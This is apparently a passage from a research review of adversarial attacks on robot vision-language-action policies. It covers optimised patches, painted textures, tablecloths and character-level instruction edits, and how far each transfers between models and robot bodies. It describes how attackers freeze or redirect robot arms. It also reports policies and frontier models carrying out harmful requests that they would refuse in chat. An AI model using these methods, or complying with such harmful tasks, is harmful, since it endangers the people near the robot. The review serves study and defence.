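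The attacks aimed closest to the motor command transferred best, which is surprising given the results on policies with the same backbone. Within the OpenVLA family, attacking the commands had worked less well than attacking the features. Tae and Lee's patch barely transferred from $\pi_0$ to $\pi_{0.5}$, and they concluded that an attacker needs the deployed policy's gradients. Yet the same kind of attack, built on FastWAM, lowered the performance of $\pi_0$ by 41.5 points more than the random patch did. It lowered the performance of OpenVLA-OFT, which has no denoising steps, by 32 points.

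The two sets of results are compatible if a patch transfers through whatever two policies share. OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT share an encoder but not an action head, so a patch that disturbs the encoder works on both. FastWAM and $\pi_0$ have different encoders, but they learned the same movements from the same demonstrations. To change FastWAM's final state, a patch has to disturb whatever in the image determines how the arm should move. Other policies trained on those demonstrations probably depend on much the same information, even if they represent it differently.

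This interpretation is a guess from the success rates, and UPA-RFAS doesn't fit it well. That attack targets visual features, but it harmed $\pi_0$ and OpenVLA-OFT more than FastWAM. Liu and colleagues did not measure how similarly the five policies respond to the patch. They also built every patch on a single surrogate, so the ranking of attacks might change if the surrogate were $\pi_0$.

### The pattern and the place

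The patch's position matters as much as its pattern. Liu and colleagues moved the optimised patches from under the target object to three fixed spots on the table and repeated all the trials. With the size version, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate rose from 49.25% to between 75.25% and 86.25%, and LaWAM's rose from 41.75% to between 80.25% and 91.25%. On FastWAM, the optimised patch did less harm at any of the three spots than a random patch did under the object.

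This raises the possibility that much of the effect is interference at a critical spot. An object that the robot must grasp is the worst place for visual clutter, whatever the clutter looks like. The table splits up the fall from clean performance, in percentage points, for the size version:

| Policy | Random patch under the object | Optimised patch at the worst tabletop spot | Sum of the two | Optimised patch under the object |
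|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 33.25 | 19.5 | 52.75 | 60.25 |
| LaWAM | 6.75 | 18.75 | 25.5 | 57.25 |
| Cosmos Policy | 12.5 | 21.75 | 34.25 | 57.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 8.75 | 21.0 | 29.75 | 47.0 |
| $\pi_0$ | 16.75 | 43.0 | 59.75 | 68.75 |

On the surrogate, the patch's location accounts for more than half of the damage, since a random patch in the same place causes 33 of the 60 points of damage. On the four victims, location accounts for only 12% to 24%, so most of the damage to them depends on the optimised pattern.

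But the pattern's effect depends on where the patch is placed. On every policy, the optimised patch under the object did more harm than the separate effects of pattern and position added together, and on LaWAM it did more than twice as much. That sum is probably too high, because Liu and colleagues did not test random patches at the tabletop spots, where clutter alone would cause some of the failures. These results suggest that the pattern transfers but does most of its harm where the robot has to see accurately.

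The search optimised the patch for positions under objects, so moving it away from them also takes it out of the conditions it was built for. Lu, Jiang and colleagues found that a change of position can make a patch ineffective. When they copied their patch from one corner of the image to the other three, FastWAM succeeded in 93.5% to 95% of trials, about as often as with a random patch, but it never succeeded when they rebuilt the patch for each corner. Liu and colleagues' patch is probably less tied to one position, because they optimised it for ten tasks with objects in different places. Rebuilding it for the middle of the table would show how much of its loss of effect comes from no longer being under an object.

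The same sensitivity may explain why the TAPDreamer patch left FastWAM with a 41.5% success rate in Liu and colleagues' test and 0% in the original. A patch lying in the scene shifts and changes shape in the image as the wrist camera moves, and the arm can cover it, whereas a patch pasted onto the image stays fixed.

In six tasks that involve two objects, Liu and colleagues also moved the patch from under the first object to under the second. No policy then completed more than 10% of its trials, and in most failures the robot had already dealt with the first object. The researchers present this as a way to choose which object to disrupt. The result is stronger evidence that the patch's location matters than that its pattern does, because they did not try a random patch in this test, and anything disruptive under the second object would produce the same sequence of events.

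The patch lay on the table from the start, yet the robot usually handled the first object without trouble. The patch therefore seems to disrupt the robot mostly when the hand comes close to it, perhaps because it then fills much of the wrist camera's view. $\pi_0$ is a partial exception. It had finished with the first object in only 63% to 69% of its failures, and a patch in the middle of the table harmed its performance more than that of any other policy.

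### Two very different results for UPA-RFAS on $\pi_0$

In the original test by Lu and colleagues, UPA-RFAS lowered $\pi_0$'s success rate from 92% to 86%. In Liu and colleagues' test, it lowered the rate from 93% to 49%. The random patch alone lowered it to 76.25%, so 16.75 of the 44 points come from having a large square under the object. The other 27.25 points still far exceed the 6-point drop in the original test.

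The experiments differed in at least two ways. Lu and colleagues built their patch on OpenVLA, while Liu and colleagues rebuilt the attack on FastWAM, which generates actions by flow matching, as $\pi_0$ does. Lu and colleagues also followed earlier work in placing the patch where it would not hide any objects, whereas Liu and colleagues placed it where it did the most harm.

Placement could account for a large part of the difference. Liu and colleagues' patch lowered $\pi_0$'s success rate by 69 points under the object but only 16 to 43 points elsewhere on the table, and UPA-RFAS is a weaker attack. Other evidence suggests that UPA-RFAS transfers poorly between backbones in something closer to its original form. Lu, Jiang and colleagues built UPA-RFAS and UADA patches on the VLAs those attacks were designed for, then tried them on FastWAM. FastWAM succeeded in 76.55% of trials with the UPA-RFAS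 patch and 75.85% with the UADA patch, compared with 81.45% with a random patch. With 2,000 trials per condition, those differences are probably real but small.

These results don't separate the effect of the surrogate model from the effect of the patch's placement. That would take another set of trials, with the original OpenVLA patch under the object while $\pi_0$ controls the arm. Until someone runs them, neither 86% nor 49% is a reliable measure of how well $\pi_0$ resists transferred attacks.

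### Transfer without a foundation model

Small policies trained for a single task also share weaknesses. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods of behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy recorded demonstrations. The policies share the design of their image encoder (ResNet-18, a small convolutional network), the demonstrations and the simulated arm, but no foundation model.

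The attack adds one fixed, faint pattern to every image from both cameras, changing each pixel value by at most 16 levels out of 256. In the Can task the robot moves a soda can to a bin, and in the Square task it fits a square nut over a rod. These are success rates in per cent with random noise of the same strength, and with a pattern built on Diffusion Policy, which generates actions by removing noise step by step:

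| Victim | Can, random noise | Can, pattern built on Diffusion Policy | Square, random noise | Square, pattern built on Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained Diffusion Policy | 99 | 0 | 96 | 12 |
| Vanilla behaviour cloning (direct regression) | 72 | 1 | 64 | 4 |
| LSTM-GMM (with a memory of past images) | 83 | 11 | 41 | 0 |
| VQ-BET (a transformer that picks action codes) | 93 | 50 | 68 | 22 |

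The fifth method, implicit behaviour cloning, almost never completed these two tasks even without an attack, so its results can't show whether attacks transfer to it.

Attacks can transfer much better in one direction than the other. In the Square task, patterns built on the other four methods left Diffusion Policy with success rates of 87% to 93%, while the pattern built on Diffusion Policy disabled most of those methods. Transfer also depends on how much error the task tolerates. When the robot only had to lift a cube, transferred patterns left three of the methods with success rates of at least 93%, and even the separately trained copy of Diffusion Policy succeeded 97% of the time.

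These results make it less surprising that Liu and colleagues' patch transferred between large policies with unrelated weights. Sharing the same demonstrations and task can be enough for an attack to transfer, at least when the encoders have the same design. Kalra and colleagues leave open whether the cause is shared visual features or similar architectures, training losses or behaviour.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning can show whether attacks transfer without shared training data, because each agent gathers its own experience by trial and error. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) tested agents trained with three algorithms on four Atari games. Attacks built on one agent lowered the scores of others trained with the same algorithm from different starting weights. The attacks were less effective across algorithms but still did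 substantial harm in most games. Transfer therefore doesn't require a common dataset, though the agents in each comparison had the same network design and played the same game.

Transfer between such agents can be very one-sided. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) reports that on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, 98% of the adversarial states found for a controller trained with the PPO algorithm also worked on one trained with A2C. Only 13% of those found for the A2C controller worked on the PPO controller.

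*Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2021) reports the most extreme case of transfer. Korkmaz computed a harmful change from a single frame of one Atari game and added it to every frame of a different game, played by a different agent. She measured the drop in the agent's score as a share of the gap between its normal score and the worst possible score. With one method of computing the change, the drop ranged from 31% to 99% across six games, compared with at most 8% for random noise of the same size. With another method, the drop was above 90% in two games, 30% in one, and no greater than with noise in the other three.

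Korkmaz argues that the games contain correlated non-robust features. In some games the change pushed many different decisions towards the same action, as expected if it imitated a feature that the agent uses. But the games look quite different, and in half of them a change taken from another game did at least as much harm as one from the game itself. Patterns learned from one game's images would not obviously carry over so well. The agents were all versions of the same kind of network, so the cause may lie partly in how such networks process images. This explanation may also apply to the behaviour-cloning policies, which share an encoder design, but much less to FastWAM, OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_0$, whose architectures differ far more.

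## Altered instructions and the language model inside the policy

Robot policies built from a vision-language model also contain a language model, and language models are known to be vulnerable to adversarial text such as jailbreaks. Gupta and colleagues found that this text sometimes transfers between vision-language models, apparently more often when they contain the same language model. OpenVLA, UniVLA and CronusVLA all contain Llama 2, so if robot policies inherit this weakness, one altered instruction might disrupt all three.

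### From instruction to motor command

A tokenizer splits the instruction into tokens before it reaches the language model, so an attacker can't change a word slightly, as they can a pixel. They have to replace, add or delete whole characters or words, and instructions give them few words to change. "Put the bowl on the plate", for example, has only six.

Text does give the attacker one advantage, which *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026) emphasises. The policy receives the altered instruction intact every time it plans new commands, whereas the arm can cover an adversarial patch or the wrist camera can turn away from it. In the paper's tests, $\pi_{0.5}$ executed five commands per plan, so it would receive the instruction 104 times in a trial of 520 steps.

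### Why policies don't refuse

Karne and Balaji (2026) point out in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* that a policy that outputs only motor commands cannot decline a request in words. They gave $\pi_{0.5}$ five ordinary LIBERO tasks, each with a reason attached, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. The policy completed 97.1% of trials when the reason was harmless and between 95.4% and 96.6% when it was harmful, whether the wording only implied the harm or stated it.

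Karne and Balaji also trained a linear classifier to detect harmful intent from the models' activations. It worked almost perfectly on the parent language models and vision-language models, but less well after robot training. For implied harm, its score (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) was 0.27 lower for OpenVLA-OFT than for its parent, and 0.20 lower for $\pi_{0.5}$ than for its parent. The information may still be present in a form that a linear classifier can't detect. The result also doesn't establish whether the parents would have refused, only that they represent harmful intent.

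Switching a model's output from text to robot control can remove most of its refusals, even without any robot training. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven frontier models with unchanged weights. The models refused 73% of harmful requests in text, but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot, depending on the interface.

Policies can learn a substitute for refusal if their training data include one. *HazardArena* (2026) reports that $\pi_0$, fine-tuned only on safe tasks, completed 39.6% of trials on matched hazardous tasks with a real arm. When the fine-tuning also included refusals, it completed 0.4%, and its success on safe tasks did not fall. But such training can be narrow. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) reports that several policies that avoid a prohibited task when they are in control from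 the start still complete it when they take over partway through.

A jailbreak uses adversarial text to overcome a refusal, but a policy that never refuses will carry out a harmful task on a plain request. Attackers who target such policies therefore mostly try to make the robot fail, or do something other than what its user asked.

### Where the sensitivity to wording comes from

Watts and Cui (2026) found in *Rephrase Before You Act* that $\pi_{0.5}$ turned on a stove in every trial when told to "switch on the stove", but in only 2% of trials when told to "switch on the hot plate". They concluded that policies do not inherit their parent models' robustness to wording.

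Much of this sensitivity seems to come from fine-tuning, since LIBERO gives each task a single fixed instruction. Watts and Cui compared pairs of instructions that differed by one edit. On tasks from the policy's fine-tuning data, 44% of pairs produced significantly different success rates, compared with 5% on other tasks, about the rate expected by chance. Convoluted rewordings cut success from 97% to 47% on the fine-tuned tasks and made no measurable difference on the others. Zhan, Chen and colleagues give a compatible explanation in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*: strong visual signals overwhelm the language and leave policies overfitted to particular phrasings.

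Experiments inside the policies have traced the error to different places. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that when a paraphrase fails, the language backbone preserves the correct task information but the action part mishandles it. Puthumanaillam and colleagues, who mostly changed a few characters in the instruction, traced the effect in $\pi_{0.5}$ to the internal vectors for the altered word. When they restored those vectors to their normal values, the policy's first commands no longer resembled those for the attacker's task.

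Both findings could be right, because a misspelling makes the tokenizer split a word into unfamiliar pieces and a paraphrase usually doesn't. A policy may inherit its weakness to misspellings from the language model, along with the tokenizer, and acquire its weakness to paraphrases during robot training. Testing the language model and the policy on the same altered instructions would help to show where each weakness comes from.

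### Results of the text attacks

In *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models*, Jones, Robey and colleagues (2025) adapted a jailbreak search to robots. According to Puthumanaillam and colleagues, the resulting text could make OpenVLA output low-level commands chosen by the attacker, and often kept doing so over many steps. Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) write in *When Alignment Fails* that the text could also transfer to other models, but they give no figures.

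Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, tested the method on three policies alongside two image attacks: FreezeVLA, which optimises images to make the robot ignore instructions, and a standard pixel attack. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the arm stayed still throughout:

| Victim | Text method of Jones, Robey and colleagues | FreezeVLA | Standard pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
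| OpenVLA | 79.1 | 95.4 | 17.0 |
| SpatialVLA | 6.9 | 73.3 | 20.1 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 0.0 | 59.8 | 2.5 |

The text method worked well only on OpenVLA. Li and colleagues attribute such differences to the way each policy encodes actions, and consider policies that use simple bins the most vulnerable. SpatialVLA also uses a form of binning, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. On OpenVLA, the text method did much better than the standard pixel attack, so image attacks did not always beat text attacks in the table.

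Yan and colleagues tested their attack suite, VLA-Fool, on a single fine-tuned OpenVLA. Their text attacks caused average failure rates of 40% to 82%, and a patch on the robot's arm caused a rate of 100%. The main results omit the failure rate without an attack. A limit of 200 steps per trial may also have caused failures on the Long suite, where other policies typically need more than 300 steps. The figures therefore overstate the harm done by the text attacks, though it's hard to tell by how much.

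In *SABER*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to make slight edits to instructions, rewarding it when the edits made $\pi_{0.5}$ fail. The model then edited instructions for new tasks, both for $\pi_{0.5}$ and for five other policies. Average success fell from 93.9% to 73.3%. The drop was 16.7 percentage points on $\pi_{0.5}$ and between 15.0 and 26.7 points on the others, so what the model had learned also worked against policies it had not been trained to attack.

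The trained attacker may not have learned much, however. GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model without this training, lowered success by 14.5 points with the same editing tools, compared with 16.7 for the trained one. With 60 trials per policy, that difference could easily be due to chance. Testing random edits of the same length would show how much of the harm requires skill, as a random patch does for images.

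Puthumanaillam and colleagues took on the harder problem of making the robot complete a different task, chosen by the attacker, with an instruction that still read like the original. They counted only episodes in which the policy could complete both the original task and the attacker's when given unaltered instructions. The attack changed an average of 3.4 characters and succeeded in 82.8% to 97.5% of these episodes, depending on which of nine policies it targeted. It also worked on a real SO-100 arm.

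For each policy and episode, the search tried candidate instructions on the victim policy and kept one that worked. A success rate of 95% therefore means that a harmful wording nearly always exists close to the original. It is weak evidence of how much harm a typical typing error would do.

The results for $\pi_0$-FAST show how much an attack's success depends on the attacker's aim. The method of Jones, Robey and colleagues never froze this policy's arm, but Puthumanaillam and colleagues redirected it in 95.6% of eligible episodes. Freezing the arm probably requires behaviour that the demonstrations rarely contain, whereas redirecting it only requires another task that the policy already knows. The failure to freeze the arm is therefore poor evidence that $\pi_0$-FAST resists adversarial text.

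### A shared weakness, a shared method and a shared input

Papers on these attacks often describe a vulnerability as "shared" or an attack as "transferable", but the words can mean three different things:

- A shared weakness means that several policies fail in the same kind of way, for example when someone changes a few letters.
- A shared method means that one procedure finds a harmful input for each of several policies, even if the inputs differ.
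- A shared input means that one fixed text, found on one policy, also harms others without any changes.

An attack transfers, in the usual sense, only when the same input works on more than one model. A method can succeed on every policy without producing any text that works on two of them. The practical risk also differs, because an attacker can prepare a shared input elsewhere but needs access to each policy, or at least many trials on it, to apply a method.

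| Study | Policies attacked | Where the text came from | What the results support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, testing the method of Jones, Robey and colleagues | 3 | Gradient-guided search | A method that works mainly on OpenVLA |
| Yan and colleagues | 1 | Searched for or written by hand | A weakness in one policy |
| Wu and colleagues | 6 | New edits from an attacker trained on $\pi_{0.5}$ | A shared weakness and a shared method |
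| Puthumanaillam and colleagues | 9 | New search for each policy and episode | A shared weakness and a shared method |

Wu and colleagues come closest to showing transfer, because their attacker applied what it had learned on one policy to five others. The attacker carries over, but they do not report trying any single edited instruction on several policies. Among these studies, only Yan and colleagues claim a shared input, in their remark about Jones, Robey and colleagues.

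Policies can share a weakness for different reasons. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) finds that $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7 are both highly sensitive to directional words, but that this sensitivity is located in different layers of the two models. It also finds that both are comparatively insensitive to abstract rephrasing, which suggests that the large effects Watts and Cui measured depend on the kind of edit.

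Some ordinary rewordings of instructions have been tested on two policies, with mixed results. Watts and Cui found that replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered the score of $\pi_0$ by 19 points and that of $\pi_{0.5}$ by 56. Other edits affected the two policies differently. Adding a colour, for example, helped $\pi_0$ on some tasks and hurt it on others, but only hurt $\pi_{0.5}$. The two policies also share an ancestor, so even the "dish" result doesn't show that the effects of wording transfer between unrelated language models.

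Karne and Balaji's experiment compared less closely related policies. Adding a sentence with a reason to the instruction barely affected $\pi_{0.5}$, but OpenVLA-OFT failed all 560 trials with such a sentence, even when the reason was harmless. Without the sentence, it succeeded in 19 of 20. The failures did not transfer between the two policies, but nobody had optimised the sentences to cause them, so a search aimed at several policies at once might still find text that makes them all fail.

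### Text and images as routes for transfer

The evidence that the same adversarial input works against several models is much stronger for images. Liu and colleagues built a patch on FastWAM, and the same patch harmed four other policies. *UniTexture* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a fixed texture on an object in the scene transferred to other models without further optimisation.

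One likely reason is that many policies rely more on the image than on the instruction. In Wu and colleagues' tests, edited instructions lowered success by 48.9 points on the Goal suite but by only 8.9 to 15.5 on the other three. Only the instruction distinguishes Goal's tasks from one another, whereas in the other suites a policy can often guess much of the task from the scene. Watts and Cui cite earlier work in which even nonsensical instructions left success on LIBERO intact. Text attacks may therefore become more effective as policies get better at following instructions.

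A policy's robustness to altered images is also a poor predictor of its robustness to altered text. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) finds that policies rank differently under ordinary visual changes than under paraphrased instructions. Cosmos Policy came second for visual robustness but fifth for success with paraphrased instructions.

Altered text is easier to repair than an altered image. Puthumanaillam and colleagues' attack on $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 95.1% of eligible episodes on the Goal suite without a defence, and in 31.8% when a spelling corrector was applied to the instruction first. Replacing each instruction with the closest one from a list of known tasks reduced this to 7.4%, while the policy kept 94.2% of its normal success. That defence suits a robot with a fixed set of jobs, but it prevents the robot from following open-ended instructions, which are a main reason for putting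 a language model in the policy.

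## Different robot bodies

A patch would be a much more serious threat if it worked on every robot whose policy came from the same pretrained model, regardless of the robot's arm and cameras. The inherited-backbone explanation predicts something close to this for policies tuned from one checkpoint, but no published experiment appears to test it directly. The nearest evidence is from researchers who built patches using recordings of one real arm and tried them on a simulated arm of another make.

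### How one model comes to control several robots

Open X-Embodiment pools more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. To learn from such a mixture, a model needs a common format for commands. OpenVLA's developers kept recordings of single arms and expressed each command as movements of the hand and gripper, so the number of joints doesn't matter. They also scaled each dataset separately. The model's output $u$ lies between −1 and 1, and the robot receives

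$$a = q_{1} + \frac{u + 1}{2}\,(q_{99} - q_{1})$$

where $q_1$ and $q_{99}$ are the 1st and 99th percentiles of that command in recordings of the robot in question. A patch that shifts $u$ by 0.2 therefore moves the command by a tenth of the robot's usual range. If that range is 2 cm, the error is 2 mm per command, and if it is 6 cm, the error is 6 mm. The same disturbance inside the network could be harmless on one robot and ruin the task on another.

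Policies that also control two-armed robots or humanoids need a more flexible format. $\pi_0$ pads every command with zeros to the length its largest robot needs, and masks the image slots for cameras a robot lacks. GR00T N1 has a shared core and small separate networks for each body, which read the joint positions and produce the commands. In either design, an attack on the shared part could reach every body, but what the robot then does depends on its body.

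Dai and colleagues give an example of how much the physical meaning of a command matters. They optimised the surface pattern of a plate to push the commands of $\pi_{0.5}$ in one chosen direction. The policy completed 33% of LIBERO's Spatial tasks with an upward push and 91% with a downward push. Their explanation is that the gripper approaches objects from above, so an upward push keeps it away from them, while a downward push often matches its intended movement. The two patterns might rank differently on a robot that reaches in from the side.

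### Cameras and the control loop

A change of body usually moves the cameras too. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RefCloth*, measured how much depends on which camera sees an attack. They built an adversarial pattern for a tablecloth, 60 by 40 centimetres, using OpenVLA-OFT, and tried it on $\pi_{0.5}$. In LIBERO's Object suite they showed the pattern to one camera at a time while the other saw a plain cloth:

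| Cameras that saw the pattern | Success rate over 100 trials (%) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 98 |
| External camera only | 88 |
| Wrist camera only | 75 |
| Both | 34 |

The cloth filled about 12% of the external image and 34% of the wrist image. Putting the pattern in both views caused a 64-point loss, almost twice the sum of the losses from each view alone. In 38 trials, the policy succeeded with the pattern in either view alone but failed with it in both. Moving one camera so that the attack is out of its view could therefore make a robot much safer, even with the same policy.

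Across all four suites, $\pi_0$ had a success rate of 13.25% with the cloth and $\pi_{0.5}$ had 49%, compared with 56% and 86.4% with random patterns of the same strength. Transfer from the OpenVLA family to $\pi_0$ was much stronger than Lu and colleagues had found with a patch, and the size of the cloth explains much of the difference. When Liu, Li and colleagues applied the earlier attack's objective to an ordinary patch, $\pi_0$ still completed 63.25% of its tasks, compared with 25.25% when they applied it to the cloth, and the arm was the same in all of these tests.

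Robot bodies also differ in timing. $\pi_0$ sent 20 commands per second to the Franka and UR5e arms and processed new images every 0.8 seconds. On the other robots, it sent 50 commands per second and processed new images every 0.5 seconds. The same patch could therefore cause errors that fade on one robot and build up on another.

### From a real WidowX to a simulated Franka

BridgeData V2 contains recordings of a WidowX 250, a small black arm with six joints. LIBERO simulates a Franka Panda, which is larger, mostly white, and has seven joints. Lu and colleagues built patches on BridgeData V2 footage and tested them in LIBERO, as did Fu and colleagues. Lu and colleagues label their results "physical", but only the footage was real, and the attacked robot was always the simulated Panda.

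These are the average success rates, in per cent, for the feature-space patch of Lu and colleagues:

| Victim in LIBERO | No patch | Patch built on LIBERO footage | Patch built on BridgeData V2 footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, one version per suite | 76.5 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all suites | 98.25 | 5.75 | 40.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one version per suite | 97.0 | 43.5 | 61.5 |
| $\pi_0$ | 92.0 | 86.0 | 83.5 |

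The patch built on WidowX footage still did a lot of damage within the OpenVLA family, but on OpenVLA-OFT it did clearly less than the patch built on LIBERO footage. Neither patch had much effect on $\pi_0$, and the difference between them there could easily be due to chance.

Results differed much more between suites than the averages suggest. For the separately tuned versions of OpenVLA-OFT, changing the footage used to train the patch made no measurable difference in Spatial, where success was 66% with the LIBERO patch and 69% with the BridgeData patch. In Object, success was 43% with the LIBERO patch and 74% with the BridgeData patch. The Long version was again hit hardest, with success at 27%, although this time the surrogate had not been tuned on LIBERO. Long tasks are evidently easier to disrupt, whichever footage is used to train the patch.

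Lu and colleagues offer two reasons why the BridgeData patches transfer less well. The first, which seems plausible, is that real footage has more clutter, blur and distortion than simulated footage. The second is that smoothing and mechanical slack help a real robot absorb bad commands, but that can't explain these figures because the tests didn't use a real robot.

Fu and colleagues found almost no penalty for the change of footage. Their VLA-Hijack patch, which imitates a robot arm, caused an average failure rate of 63.68% over 12 victims when they built it on BridgeData V2. The eight older attacks that they rebuilt on the same footage reached only 18% to 21%, barely above random noise at 16%. The table gives average failure rates for each family of four victims, in per cent:

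| Victims | Random noise | UADA, LIBERO footage | UADA, BridgeData V2 footage | VLA-Hijack, LIBERO footage | VLA-Hijack, BridgeData V2 footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 31.9 | 97.2 | 35.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| UniVLA | 6.9 | 18.4 | 9.4 | 73.6 | 73.5 |
| CronusVLA | 9.6 | 12.7 | 10.9 | 21.1 | 17.8 |

The OpenVLA versions again raise the overall average. But wherever VLA-Hijack worked with LIBERO footage, it worked just as well with footage of a different arm. The part of its objective that copies the real arm's features must have copied a WidowX, yet the patch misled policies that control a Panda. If the false-arm account is right, the policies respond to something the two arms have in common. But the attack also suppresses features across the whole scene, and that suppression could be what transfers instead.

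The two papers report very different results for UADA. Both teams built the attack on the original OpenVLA with BridgeData V2 footage and tested it on the LIBERO versions of OpenVLA. Lu and colleagues report a success rate of 0% in every suite, while Fu and colleagues' failure rates imply an average success rate of about 64%. Placement or some detail of the optimisation may explain the difference. Until someone finds the cause, it is unclear whether attacks on OpenVLA's commands still work when the footage changes.

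### What the change of footage leaves untested

These results don't isolate the effect of a new robot body on a patch. BridgeData and LIBERO frames differ in the arm, but also in the kitchen, the objects, the camera position and the realism of the image. Both groups also used different surrogate models for the two datasets: a version of OpenVLA tuned on one LIBERO suite for LIBERO footage, and the original OpenVLA for BridgeData footage. For OpenVLA-OFT trained on all suites, the drop from 94% to 59% of normal successes lost could have come from any of these changes.

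The experiments are also an easier test than a real change of body in one respect. Lu and colleagues describe their surrogate as a model trained on BridgeData V2, but the original OpenVLA was trained on a large part of Open X-Embodiment, which includes both WidowX and Franka recordings. Its encoder had therefore adapted to both arms before anyone built a patch on it. The results show that an attacker doesn't need footage of the victim's arm, but not that a patch built on a policy trained on only one arm would work on a policy trained on only another.

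Even so, the results suggest that these patches don't work only by exploiting the exact look of the arm in their training footage. If they did, VLA-Hijack should have done much worse with the wrong arm.

### Painted objects and the same arm

Attacks on the surface of an object show how well transfer works when the body stays fixed. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Tex3D*, optimised the colours of an object in LIBERO while leaving its shape unchanged. The simulator can't supply gradients for an object's appearance, so they rendered the object in a second program that can, and matched its pose and lighting to the simulated scene. They also gave more weight to the moments when the camera image changes fastest, such as the grasp. These are failure rates in per cent, averaged over the four suites:

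| Surrogate, then victim | Victim with a random-noise texture | Victim with the transferred texture |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, then OpenVLA-OFT | 7.2 | 66.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, then OpenVLA | 31.1 | 73.7 |
| $\pi_0$, then $\pi_{0.5}$ | 7.4 | 54.8 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, then $\pi_0$ | 10.7 | 60.6 |
| OpenVLA, then $\pi_0$ | 10.7 | 39.7 |
| OpenVLA, then $\pi_{0.5}$ | 7.4 | 32.1 |
| $\pi_0$, then OpenVLA | 31.1 | 52.5 |
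| $\pi_0$, then OpenVLA-OFT | 7.2 | 42.7 |

Textures transferred best within a family, as inheritance predicts, but they did substantial harm across families. The two $\pi$ rows contrast with the result from Tae and Lee, whose patch barely transferred from $\pi_0$ to $\pi_{0.5}$. The two policies' separate robot training evidently doesn't protect them from each other's attacks in general. A texture may affect a policy more than a patch at the edge of a wrist image because it is on an object the robot has to handle.

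The UniTexture attack of Dai and colleagues is a harder test because one texture must work on all ten tasks in a suite, whereas by their account Tex3D optimises a separate texture for each task. Textures built on $\pi_{0.5}$ cut OpenVLA's success rate to between 26% and 61%, which is 12 to 27 points lower than with a random-noise texture on the same object. Textures built on OpenVLA left $\pi_{0.5}$ with a success rate between 92% and 97%, about the same as with noise. OpenVLA is generally much more sensitive to how objects look. In Spatial, painting the bowl with random noise cut OpenVLA's success rate from 77% to 53%, while that of $\pi_{0.5}$ went from 99% to 98%. Any comparison between two robot bodies would have to allow for such differences, since one robot may fail more often only because its policy is fragile.

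### Trials on real robots

Chen, Huang and colleagues also printed their objects and tested them on a real Franka Panda with a single camera. LIBERO uses the same type of arm, so the test changes only the realism and the scene. With 100 trials per task, the policy failed 66.8% to 67.6% of the time as they varied the object's position. With flat patches, it failed 40.8% to 50.8% of the time, or 49.8% to 56.6% when the optimisation allowed for changes of view. The comparison doesn't include a plain printed object, so it isn't clear how many of the failures the texture caused. The results do suggest that an attack can still work when moved from simulation to a real arm of the same type.

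Other physical trials are mostly smaller:

| Study | Robot | Trials under attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Not named | Three tasks, three times each | All failed |
| Wang, Xu and Li | WidowX | 20 | 15 failed |
| Lu, Jiang and colleagues, on FastWAM | SO-101 | 50 | All failed |

Nine failures in nine trials are not conclusive, because a policy with a true success rate of 28% would fail all nine about one time in twenty. Lu and colleagues also don't name the policy on their robot, so readers can't tell how closely it was related to the surrogate. Liu and colleagues report that printed versions of both their patches disrupted a real robot, but their main text gives no figures. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* also tests a patch on a real robot, built from only the first part of a robot's movement.

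Together these trials cover at least three makes of arm and show that policies on several bodies are vulnerable. That is a much weaker finding than one attack working on all of them. No trial tested whether a pattern that worked on one real arm also worked on another.

### Comparisons that nobody has published

The most important missing experiment is to fine-tune one checkpoint for two different arms, build an adversarial patch against one of the resulting policies, and test it unchanged on the other, with a random patch for comparison. No published study appears to have done this, so the claim that an attack on a shared backbone transfers between robot bodies rests on inference from other kinds of transfer.

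Lu, Jiang and colleagues used separate patches for LIBERO and the two-armed RoboTwin benchmark. Liu, Li and colleagues extend their tablecloth tests to RoboTwin 2.0 and to another policy, X-VLA. None of the other attack studies discussed here provides evidence on whether a pattern can transfer from a one-armed robot to a two-armed one.

No published study appears to have tested a transferred patch on a humanoid either, even though GR00T N1 was designed for humanoids. The attacks on vision-language-action and world action models described here all involve arms on a fixed base. Researchers have studied adversarial patches for driving systems, but a patch that fools several road-scene models is little evidence of whether one would transfer between a car and a robot arm that share a backbone.

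The missing test between arms would be fairly easy to run in simulation. LIBERO runs on a toolkit called robosuite, which includes several other arms. Researchers could record the same tasks with a Panda and a UR5e, keep the table, objects and external camera fixed, and tune two copies of one checkpoint, one on each set of recordings. They could then build a patch on the Panda copy and test it on three policies: a second Panda copy, the UR5e copy, and a UR5e policy with an unrelated backbone. The difference in the patch's success between the first two would measure the effect of the body, and the difference between the last two would estimate how much the shared backbone adds.
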